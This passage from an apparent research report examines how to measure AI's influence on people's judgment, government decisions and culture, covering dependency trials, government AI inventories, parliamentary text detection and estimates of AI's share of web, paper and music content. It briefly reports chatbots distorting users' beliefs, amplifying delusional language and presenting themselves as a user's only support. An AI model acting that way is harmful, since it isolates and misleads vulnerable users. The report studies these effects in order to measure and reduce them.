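The scores also don't show how well someone would manage without AI. A Turkish validation study, *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*, did not test whether scores predict anything outside the questionnaire. They may not, because people judge their own abilities with AI poorly. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their results on a test, and found a correlation of only 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156). The studies came from one research programme and concerned knowledge of AI, so they don't establish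 whether people also judge their own dependence poorly. Giving the questionnaires to people who also take part in withdrawal tests would be a more direct check.

### Trials of chatbot use

Surveys can't separate the effect of chatbots on loneliness from the tendency of lonely people to use chatbots. Randomised trials can, but only for the factors that researchers assign at random. In a 2025 trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues, which Milton and colleagues summarise, people who used a chatbot for longer became lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways. But participants chose how long to chat, so lonelier people may simply have chatted more.

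Trials that assigned chatbot use have mostly found little effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions Toward AI* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the Generative AI Dependency Scale in a trial of 52 students in Singapore. Each student spent five days talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five days keeping a journal, in random order. They scored no higher on dependency after the chats than after journaling. But the researchers did not measure dependency beforehand, and students had to chat for only five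 minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

According to Sharma and colleagues, two larger research projects, led by Hannah Rose Kirk and Lennart Luettgau, found no clear long-term benefit to well-being from sustained AI use. Luettgau's team also found that people readily followed the AI's personal advice. A person's well-being can therefore stay the same while an AI gains influence over what they do, so well-being scores are a poor substitute for measuring judgment.

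Longer studies give more cause for concern but are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left. Users also chose for themselves whether to keep their companions, so declining well-being could also have driven people to the app.

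Short and long studies can find different effects without contradicting each other. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, and other work in which continued use deepened people's disconnection from friends and family. A three-week trial could easily miss that deeper disconnection.

### Effects that build up over many conversations

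Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so their figures don't show how many people are affected. Their published rate of severe reality distortion potential, 0.076% of conversations, could mean that many users are affected or very few. If everyone has 500 conversations a year, that rate gives an average of 0.38 such conversations per person. If these occur at random, about 32% of users have at least one in a year. If each affected user instead has 100, only 0.38% of users are affected, but those people are in serious trouble.

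Repeated distortions may also compound. Someone who acts on a false belief about a friend may lose that friend, and then have one fewer person to correct the next false belief. A rater could score the distortion in each conversation as mild while the person's life moved steadily away from what they value.

Some harm may be too gradual to find in any single answer. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) rates an AI's stance towards the user from 0, where it steers the user towards other people, to 6, where it presents itself as the user's only support. In the worst cases, the stance develops over many turns and can't be traced to any one sentence. A single instruction to the model removed the effect in the study's experiments.

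Outside researchers seldom have the data to follow real users in this way. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of whether chatbots amplify delusional language, had no real AI conversations from the people whose writing it examined. The researchers instead built simulated users from people's Reddit posts and had them talk to chatbots for 34 turns. This allows controlled comparisons between models, but it can't show whether real people would lose friends or stop sleeping. Anthropic says that studying disempowerment in individual users could help it design better safeguards, but this would require linking each person's private conversations over months, which makes consent and privacy much harder problems.

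### From individual judgment to collective influence

Sharma and colleagues suggest one way distorted judgment could contribute to gradual disempowerment. Before people compete against independent AI systems, they will probably compete against teams of people and AI. If those teams work faster but their output is less faithful to their human members' values, competition could fill the economy and culture with work that nobody quite intended. The argument is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

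Whether individual distortions add up depends on their direction, which the severity ratings don't record. A rare distortion that always favours the same side can matter more to a society than a common one that favours no side. Suppose 1,000 residents have an AI write their comments on the forest, with 520 opposed to clearing it and 480 in favour. If 5% of the comments state the opposite of what the resident wants, and the errors are equally common on both sides, the count becomes 518 opposed and 482 in favour. If all 50 errors turn opposition into support, the count becomes 470 to 530, and a majority appears to favour clearing.

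People can also lose collective influence while their individual judgment stays intact. In the imaginary planning office, the council's policy stopped affecting decisions because officers no longer corrected routine drafts. This could happen without any officer holding a false belief or betraying a personal value. The screening step might well have discarded their conversations as ordinary office work.

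## Measuring AI's part in government

Government records might show that the council had lost its influence, even though the planning officers' conversations with AI wouldn't. Several governments publish lists of the AI tools they use. Journalists and academics search parliamentary texts for signs of AI writing, and political scientists have spent decades testing whether policy follows what citizens want.

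### Public inventories

US federal agencies report their uses of AI every year to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB published the 2025 inventory on April 14, 2026. It lists 3,611 uses, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase in reported use cases since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, apparently because they used different versions of the 2024 list. Changes in reporting inflate both figures. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase Brookings measured. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025,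 per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said that the agency had begun to include research it used to leave out, and that its actual use of AI hadn't changed much.

Agencies labelled 445 uses (12.3%) as high-impact, compared with 351 (16.5%) under a similar label in 2024. The old label covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, but the new one applies only if AI is the "principal basis" for it. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had lost the label, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and eight had gained it. The new test is easy to escape. For example, a planning committee that approved every AI draft could still claim that the councillors' vote, not the draft, was the principal basis for its decisions. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lack some of the risk information OMB requires.

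OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research. It also lets agencies report 20 common uses in bulk, including writing first drafts and summarising long reports. An agency would report a single line for drafting with AI whether ten people did it or 10,000.

The United Kingdom publishes a record for each tool under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. There were 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Much of that growth came from departments catching up with a requirement introduced in 2024. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that no single mechanism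 counts every AI tool in use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

| | US inventory | UK records |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Almost any use of AI, from development to retirement | Tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, or deal with the public directly |
| Main gaps | Defence, intelligence and most research | Models for general policy-making, and anything exempt from freedom-of-information requests |
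| Officials' everyday use of chatbots | Reported in bulk | Usually left out |
| Number of decisions affected | Not requested | Requested, but departments can withhold it |
| How often officials overrule the tool | Not requested | No required figure |

The US list is about 29 times as long as the UK one, but their rules differ so much that the gap in length is almost no evidence of which government relies more on AI.

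### Counting decisions instead of tools

An inventory gives a tool that screens a million benefit claims the same weight as one that summarises meetings. A better count would cover how many decisions each tool affects, what is at stake, and whether officials can and do depart from its output. The number of decisions that a tool changes is

N × a × b

N is the number of decisions per year, a is the share in which an official working alone would have disagreed with the AI, and b is the share of those disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI. The table applies these measures to an invented government with 52 tools.

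| Tool | Entries | N | a | b | Decisions changed | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 50 | 0 | – | – | 0 | Staff time |
| Benefit screening | 1 | 1,000,000 | 2% | 90% | 18,000 | Money for food and rent |
| Parole risk score | 1 | 5,000 | 20% | 10% | 100 | Months in prison |

The meeting tools make up 96% of the entries and directly change no decisions, although a summary that leaves out an objection could still affect one. When a tool does change a decision, the new decision may be better. There is no neutral way to weigh 18,000 benefit payments against 100 prison terms, so it is better to report the stakes separately than to combine them into one score.

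To estimate a, officials have to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already does something close to this. The tool in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* estimates the risk of fraud when people ask for an early welfare payment, and refers the riskiest requests to an official. The official also receives a random sample of low-risk requests, and can't defer to the model because they don't know which requests it referred or how it rated them.

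Officials confirm fraud in the model's referrals 2.9 times as often as in a random sample. But DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same tool, gives the results for each group of claimants only as ratios, and the underlying percentages are not public. The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer people aged 55–65 as people aged 35–44, but officials were only 0.58 times as likely to reject the older group's referred requests. For example, if officials rejected 30% of referrals in the younger group, they would reject about 17% in the older group and overrule the model on the other 83%.

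DWP also withholds the number of requests the model screens. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, so the number could well be around a million. The department describes a human decision as the ultimate safeguard, but in the same record it says some requests are "approved automatically", so the safeguard covers only those that reach an official.

Collecting better data looks feasible. The UK's official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), describes a fictional council that uses a tool to allocate about 3,000 school places a year and tracks how often staff override it and how many appeals succeed. But staff need time to overrule a tool. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that in October 2026 an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

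### AI-style phrases in parliament

In 2025 British journalists began counting phrases that ChatGPT tends to suggest for speeches. PoliticsHome searched Hansard, the official record of Parliament, for "I rise to speak". It found 601 uses in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023. Pimlico Journal examined Commons speeches from 2007 to 2025 and found that words such as "underscores" and "streamline" had become much more common since 2022, according to TechRound's *ChatGPT takes over the Commons*.

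The comparison with 2024 exaggerates the rise, because Parliament didn't sit for several weeks around that year's general election. Compared with 2023, use of the phrase grew 2.6 times. The election also brought in hundreds of new MPs, who may have copied one another's speech openings. The Hansard Society has found that more backbench MPs now speak in debates, for less time each, which produces more openings. But that change took about 15 years, so it can't explain much of a two-year jump.

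MPs could also have picked up the style without using AI. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, words it uses unusually often became more common in science and technology podcasts. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) found a similar shift in conference talks, though it was weaker than in written abstracts.

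Phrase counts can also miss AI use. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) shows that "delve" became less common in academic abstracts soon after researchers identified it as a sign of AI. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reported that the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat mocked the phrase "I rise to speak" in the Commons. MPs who use ChatGPT may now delete it.

Comparing each MP's prepared speeches with their unscripted interventions could separate drafting from imitation. AI drafting should affect mainly the prepared speeches, while imitation should affect both. Following the same MPs over time would also rule out the effect of new MPs.

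Czuma (2026), in *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, counted long dashes with no spaces around them in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. Such dashes are common in AI writing but unusual in American press releases. Use of these dashes was stable from 2021 to 2024 and then roughly doubled in 2025. In the 224 offices present every year, the rate rose from 0.103 to 0.192 per 1,000 characters, so new offices can't account for the rise. New staff in those offices could, as could newer AI models if they use more dashes than older ones. Czuma calls the result exploratory because the study failed one of its preregistered checks on data cleaning.

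Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier instead of relying on a single marker. They took UK written statements and Swedish parliamentary motions from before ChatGPT, had AI summarise them and write new versions from the summaries, and trained the classifier to distinguish the originals from the AI versions. When they applied it to recent texts, they found a steady increase in undisclosed AI use in both parliaments from 2022. They measured the false alarm rate on texts from 2021 and most of 2022, and any estimate of the true share of AI use has to correct for it. Because the classifier was trained on texts written entirely by people or entirely by AI, it may be less reliable on a statement that a person wrote and AI polished.

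None of these studies measures human influence. A speech could read the same whether an MP had ChatGPT word their own argument or adopted an argument it suggested, but the MP may have lost some influence in the second case and none in the first.

### Lawmaking, courts and the military

Of these texts, the Swedish motions are the closest to lawmaking because they are formal proposals to parliament. There is less evidence about how AI affects the content of laws. In Britain, DSIT's *Parlex* describes a tool that officials who develop policy can use to search parliamentary records. FedScoop reports that a US health agency uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on diversity. This could increase an elected president's influence over the agency and reduce the influence of its staff.

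The number of written questions British MPs asked ministers doubled in 2025, and Commons clerks blamed AI, according to The Spectator Australia's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026). But Sky News' *Number of written questions to government departments doubles in a year* found that the rise was confined to small groups of MPs. No MP admitted using AI for questions, and some said they were repeating questions the government hadn't answered.

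For courts, the broadest data come from a UNESCO survey of judges, lawyers and other legal professionals in 96 countries, published in 2024. It found that 44% had used AI tools for work, but respondents chose whether to take part. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives better evidence about influence. Kosuke Imai and colleagues compared bail decisions made with and without a computed score of the defendant's risk of reoffending or missing court, across 1,891 cases. Seeing the score made little overall difference. An inventory would list such a tool as a high-stakes use even if it barely affected decisions. The score came from a simple formula, though, and judges might respond differently to a language model that generates arguments for a recommendation.

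Public data are weakest for the military. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a use that would be exempt from the federal inventory. Federal auditors reported in 2022 that the department had at least 685 AI projects, but a count of projects has the same weakness as a count of tools. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn instead ran an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and then decided whether to change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to trained officers.

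### Whether policy follows what citizens want

Studies of policy responsiveness come closest to measuring political influence itself. In the best-known study, from 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 proposed US policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. Once they accounted for the preferences of the affluent and the positions of interest groups, middle-income citizens had almost no independent influence.

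Critics dispute that conclusion. Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that the method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens, and noted that the model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the middle and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 60%, which is consistent with equal influence.

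Gilens and Page replied that citizens who get what they want only because the affluent want it too have no real power. Similarly, a government whose AI always followed the majority opinion of 2020 would look responsive until opinion changed, even though citizens had no real power over it.

To detect an effect of AI, a study would need a record of AI's role in each decision, which inventories don't provide. It would also need polls from before AI could have shaped people's opinions, and a comparison group of similar governments that use AI less. Even then, it would miss proposals that pollsters never ask about, including any that AI had removed from the agenda.

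It would also need a lot of data. Suppose a government adopts 40% of the proposals that most people support and 25% of those that most people oppose. If AI halved that 15-point gap, researchers would need about 4,800 proposals, half from before the change and half from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Gilens and Page's data contain about 80 proposals a year, so collecting that many would take 60 years. If the gap disappeared, collecting enough proposals to detect the change would still take 15 years.

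Local government offers much more data. The imaginary planning office decides more applications in a month than Gilens and Page had proposals for a whole year. Researchers could follow several hundred councils that change their housing policy, and compare how soon decisions follow the new policy in offices that draft with AI and in offices that don't. Decisions from the same office resemble one another, so the number of councils would matter more than the number of applications. Well-run councils may adopt AI first, so the comparison would be fairer if councils adopted it in random order.

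### Complexity of legislation

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of laws as a sign of whether people can still understand them. Researchers have measured complexity by length, sentence structure and the number of cross-references. Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson found that US federal laws remained about equally hard to read for several decades despite official campaigns for plain language. A sudden change might therefore be a sign of AI's influence.

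Standard readability formulas are easy to fool. The Flesch score, on which higher means easier, is

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A 60-word sentence with 1.6 syllables per word scores 11. Splitting it into three 20-word sentences raises the score to 51, even if readers still have to look up four other sections to understand the rule.

Testing understanding directly would be better. Researchers could describe a house extension to residents, give them the planning rules and ask whether the extension needs permission. Suppose residents get 60% of such questions right under the old rules and 45% under longer new ones, but 85% under the new rules when an AI explains them. The law has become more complex, and people understand it better in practice, but they now depend on the AI's explanation. If that explanation is wrong, they are less able to notice than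 they would have been under the old rules.

### The case for more responsive government

AI could also increase citizens' influence. Officials and politicians have limited time, so many requests go unread or wait for weeks. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a tool that looks for signs of possible harm in benefit claimants' messages, so that staff can answer those people sooner. DWP used to require every new claimant to attend an appointment before it paid an advance, but it now investigates only some requests. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that he needs AI because he gets over 500 emails a week.

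Waiting times would be the simplest data to collect, but faster replies may not give constituents more influence. An MP's office could cut its average reply time from ten days to two while the MP still takes up 20 cases a week with government departments and wins eight of them.

A better test would randomly assign incoming cases to staff working with or without AI, then compare how many people got a wrong decision corrected and how many had to appeal. It should report results separately for people who write poorly or have no internet access, since AI might help them most or leave them further behind. To measure influence on policy, the office could check whether the MP changes what they ask of ministers after receiving many letters about a bus route, and whether that happens more often when AI sorts the mail.

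## Measuring AI's part in culture

Governments list at least some of their AI tools, but nobody keeps a register of the articles, songs and pictures that AI makes, so researchers have to estimate AI's share from the works themselves. Kulveit and colleagues wanted to track AI's share of widely consumed content, which also requires data on what people read and hear.

### Two ways to estimate a share

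One method classifies articles individually. A detector scores each one, and the researcher counts those above a threshold. Some detectors, such as those made by the company Pangram, are trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Others, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because AI tends to choose more predictable words than people do.

The other method estimates AI's share of a whole collection without deciding who wrote any particular article. Weixin Liang and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) sets out the steps. Researchers take human writing, have AI paraphrase it, and record how often each word appears in the two versions. They then treat a new collection as a mixture:

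D = (1 − α)P + αQ

P describes how often words appear in human text, Q does the same for AI text, and α is AI's share. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences. If it appears in 3% of the new collection's sentences, that word implies an α of 20%, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. Different words give slightly different answers, so the method picks the α that makes all the observed sentences most likely. It does this by maximising the sum, over every sentence x, of

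log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) argues that the word method is more stable than classifying documents one by one and takes less computation. But it is worse at judging single texts. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, tested both methods on texts of known origin. The classifier was right 99.7% of the time, and the word method 93.2%.

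The word method also depends heavily on its two word lists. In a field where people already used "pivotal" in 3% of their sentences, the list above would give an estimate of 20% AI use when there was none. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this by estimating AI use in each country and field twice, once with a common human baseline and once with the group's own. AI models also differ in the words they tend to use, so *Beyond Via* (2026) fits several models and prompts at once. Light editing seems to be less of a problem. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that proofreading raised the estimate only slightly in earlier tests, in which the method's error was below 3.5%.

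### Correcting for detector errors

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share therefore mixes correct detections with false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

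true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies it to a collection in which a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 12% of the articles.

| Specificity | Estimated true share | Human work among the flagged articles |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 12.4% | 7% |
| 95% | 8.2% | 38% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 81% |

A few percentage points of specificity make a large difference because people wrote most of the articles, so even a low false-positive rate means many human-written articles are flagged. The correction adjusts the total but doesn't identify which flagged articles people wrote. In October 2026, a detector flagged nearly all of the story that had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing. The organisers put the award under review, and the writer denied using AI.

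Estimates of how the AI-generated share changes over time are more reliable than estimates of its level, as long as the detector's error rates stay constant. If the flagged share rises from 12% to 20%, the true share rises by 9.0 points if the detector's specificity is 99% and by 9.4 points if it is 95%.

An AI detector's laboratory error rate may not hold elsewhere. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a Pangram detector to wrongly flag 1% of human test texts. On web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI writing, it flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language, perhaps because website templates interfered with detection. A newer commercial detector flagged two of the 20,100 old pages it checked, which supports treating the first detector's flags as false alarms.

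### Web pages

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They used two detectors and a statistical model that corrects for false positives and false negatives. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used 490,000 English-language pages from the same archive and reported the flagged share without correcting for detector errors. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covered only English pages that were new to the Internet Archive and tested the longest paragraph of each. All three studies count text that AI edited or helped to write, as well as text it wrote alone.

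| Study | Pages | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly archived | Mid-2025 | About 35% |

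Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. AI's share of new writing is higher than its share of everything online, because much of the web is older. If 29% of pages were new and AI had a part in 35% of those, it would have a part in about 10% of all pages, the share Bestvater and colleagues found. But only 10–15% of their pages carried a publication date, and Pew Research Center, which published the study, cautions that the dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

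The gap between 10% and 32.8% is harder to explain, because both studies used the same Pangram model. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removes many login and navigation pages. They estimate that without this step, their detector would have flagged 13–19% of English pages, which is still above 10%. The two teams also set different thresholds.

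The 95% interval for the 23.6% estimate, 22.9–24.4%, understates the uncertainty. After 2021, a rise in flagged pages could mean more AI text or more false alarms, and the main model assumes that the detectors' error rates changed only once. When the researchers instead let the false-alarm rate drift gradually in a smaller pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Both versions fitted the data about equally well.

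### Papers, newspapers and images

In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied both methods to titles and abstracts of computer science papers from the preprint server arXiv. They ran the word method on up to 500 papers a month from 2020 to 2025, but ran Pangram's commercial detector on only 100 a month to save money. On papers from 2020–2022, the word method wrongly attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI, so they applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to its estimates for later papers. Pangram didn't wrongly flag any of the early papers.

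| Computer science papers | Word method, 2023 | Word method, 2025 | Pangram, 2023 | Pangram, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review papers | 12.9% | 28.2% | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | 6.2% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Both methods show a steep rise, but their estimates of its size differ. The word method gave the higher figures in 2023 and the lower ones in 2025, possibly in part because its word lists came from older AI models. The methods also measure slightly different things, since a classifier may count a whole abstract as AI-written when AI wrote only part of it.

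*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram to check 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated, with higher rates at small local papers. If its sensitivity were 90% and its specificity 99%, the correction would leave that figure at 9%, because missed articles and false alarms would cancel out. Of 200 flagged articles checked by hand, about 95% didn't disclose any use of AI.

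All of these studies of the web, papers and news relied at least partly on Pangram detectors, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. If Pangram's detectors all miss the same kind of AI text, such as text from a new model, every estimate could be too low.

There is no comparable estimate for images. Dolezal and colleagues note that researchers have generally considered detectors more accurate for images than for text, but existing studies cover only particular platforms. Some cameras and AI tools attach a signed record of how a file was made. Counting the files whose records show AI use gives only a minimum for the number of AI-made images, because a screenshot of an image doesn't keep its record.

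### What people read and hear

A thousand articles that nobody opens change culture less than one that a million people read. To measure AI's part in what people consume, researchers can weight each item by its audience:

AI share of attention = views of AI items / views of all items

Suppose AI and people each publish 50 articles a day. If each AI article has ten readers and each human one has 1,000, AI writes half the articles but gets about 1% of the reading.

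Visokay and colleagues had no readership data, so they ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the highest-ranked group, which includes Wikimedia and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% in the lowest-ranked group of small businesses and personal sites. This suggests that AI's share of reading is lower than its share of pages, though links are a rough guide to readership. Pages without human readers can still affect new AI models, because AI companies use web archives to train them.

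Weighting newspaper articles by audience could raise AI's share. Russell and colleagues found that opinion pieces at the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI-generated text. Many of the flagged pieces were by prominent public figures, and one such column may reach more people than hundreds of automated weather reports in local papers.

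Music has the best data, because streaming services record every play. Deezer, a French service, runs its own detector on new tracks. According to Europa Press' *La música generada con IA supera ya el 50%* (2026), fully AI-generated tracks had passed half of Deezer's daily uploads by July 2026. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* specifies that this happened on the busiest days in June, and that such tracks accounted for only 1–3% of plays. Deezer also says that up to 85% of those plays in 2025 were faked to collect royalties. If AI tracks get 2% of plays and 85% of those are fake, genuine listening to AI music is about 0.3% of all plays.

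Deezer's policy helps keep that figure low. Wendel (2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the company has excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations. A service that recommended these tracks could have the same uploads but far more listening to AI music.

A different Deezer statistic makes AI music look much more common. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. In a survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Many listeners evidently don't know what they have saved, but a single AI track is enough to count toward the 57%, and that is only 0.2% of a 500-track library. The measure is also very sensitive to detector errors. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of tracks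 that weren't AI-generated, about 39% of 500-track libraries with no AI music would appear to contain some.

### Changes in words and ideas

People can also pick up AI's habits themselves, as the studies of podcasts and conference talks suggest. This is a problem for the word method, which assumes that human writing stays the same. If people started using "pivotal" in 2% of their sentences instead of 1%, the method in the earlier example would estimate 10% AI use in a collection written entirely by humans.

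Word counts can also understate AI use. Bestvater and colleagues tracked a list of AI-favoured words on web pages published since ChatGPT's release. Use of these words more than doubled between early 2023 and early 2024, from 11.9 to 25.7 per 10,000 words. Two years later it was 26.0, although the share of .com pages that their AI detector flagged had risen from 3.8% to 9.4%. Newer models may use the words less, or writers may have learned to delete them.

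Vocabulary matters less to human influence than ideas do, since people can start using a word like "delve" without changing their opinions. Dolezal and colleagues compared the meaning of web pages by converting each text into a list of numbers and measuring how closely the lists matched. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than human pages were. Both groups were still very varied, with scores of 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for human pages on a scale where identical texts score 1. AI pages may also cluster on a few commercial topics, which would make them similar even if people had written them.

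The same study found that pages were more alike in meaning in months with more AI text, but AI text and similarity could both have risen over those years for separate reasons. It found no significant loss of factual accuracy or variety of style, although 83% of the Americans it surveyed thought individual writing styles were disappearing. The correlation for style was 0.24. With 33 months of data, only a correlation above about 0.34 would have been significant, so a moderate loss of variety remains possible.

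Experiments give better evidence of cause. In a study published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and gave some of them story ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories more highly, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories also resembled one another more. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found a similar loss of variety when people wrote essays with one AI model but not with another. The loss came mainly from the text the AI contributed, and the sentences people wrote themselves were no less varied. Both experiments were short, and in real life people use different models and bring their own problems to them.

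### Companionship and trust

People also pass on culture in conversation. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, worries that AI companions, tutors and debate partners could replace the people with whom someone works out what they believe. A 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. Anthropic reported the same year that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude. These figures are compatible because the survey counted teenagers who had ever tried a companion, while Anthropic measured the share of conversations with a general-purpose assistant for adults.

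Neither figure shows whether AI replaced human company. In the Common Sense survey, 80% of the teenagers who used companions said they spent more time with real friends than with the companions. It would be more informative to track how many hours the same people spend talking with others before and after they start using a companion, which would avoid assuming that time spent chatting with AI replaces time with friends.

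Surveys of trust have a similar problem with wording. In Deezer's survey of 9,000 people, only 17% said they trusted AI, though 49% used it at least weekly. Pew Research Center found in September 2025 that 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, but the two figures aren't comparable because the questions and countries differ. It is better to ask the same people about both, as the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, did in an international survey in 2025. It found more trust in AI chatbots than in elected representatives. Even then, people may have different tasks in mind, such as a chatbot explaining a tax form and a representative setting the tax. A political scandal could also widen the gap without any change in how people see AI.

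### Who counts as the author

Some people would object that a rising AI share is a poor measure of human influence, because a person who directs an AI may still be the author. If a scientist has AI turn her argument into fluent English, the argument is still hers, and it may reach readers who would otherwise have ignored it. Listeners drew a similar distinction in Deezer's survey, where 45% found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54% found it unacceptable for the artist to use it to make a whole track with little human involvement.

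As with MPs' speeches, detectors can't show whose argument a text makes. They also disagree about which texts AI helped to write. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 texts that people had written with AI, which typically produced about three-quarters of the text. Pangram's open model flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%. Estimates of AI's share therefore depend largely on what counts as AI-written. Drafts and prompts would be better evidence of authorship.

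The share can also understate AI's part. Sahoo distinguishes producing culture from selecting it, and ranking systems already influence which songs and articles people come across. If musicians shorten their introductions because a ranking system favours songs that start quickly, AI has shaped the music, but a detector would correctly label every track human. Sahoo proposes an index that would count both selection and production, but researchers would first need records of what each platform showed to whom.

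Platforms could measure the effect of ranking by randomly giving some users a simpler feed, such as newest first, and comparing what the two groups read or hear. To measure listeners' influence, they would also need to check whether the selection changes when listeners want something else. The share of AI music on a service would not show this, since two services could have the same share even if only one let listeners refuse it. Deezer planned to add a switch by the end of 2026 that keeps AI tracks out of search results, and 41% of streaming users in its survey said they would like to filter such music out.

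## Testing whether a measure is valid

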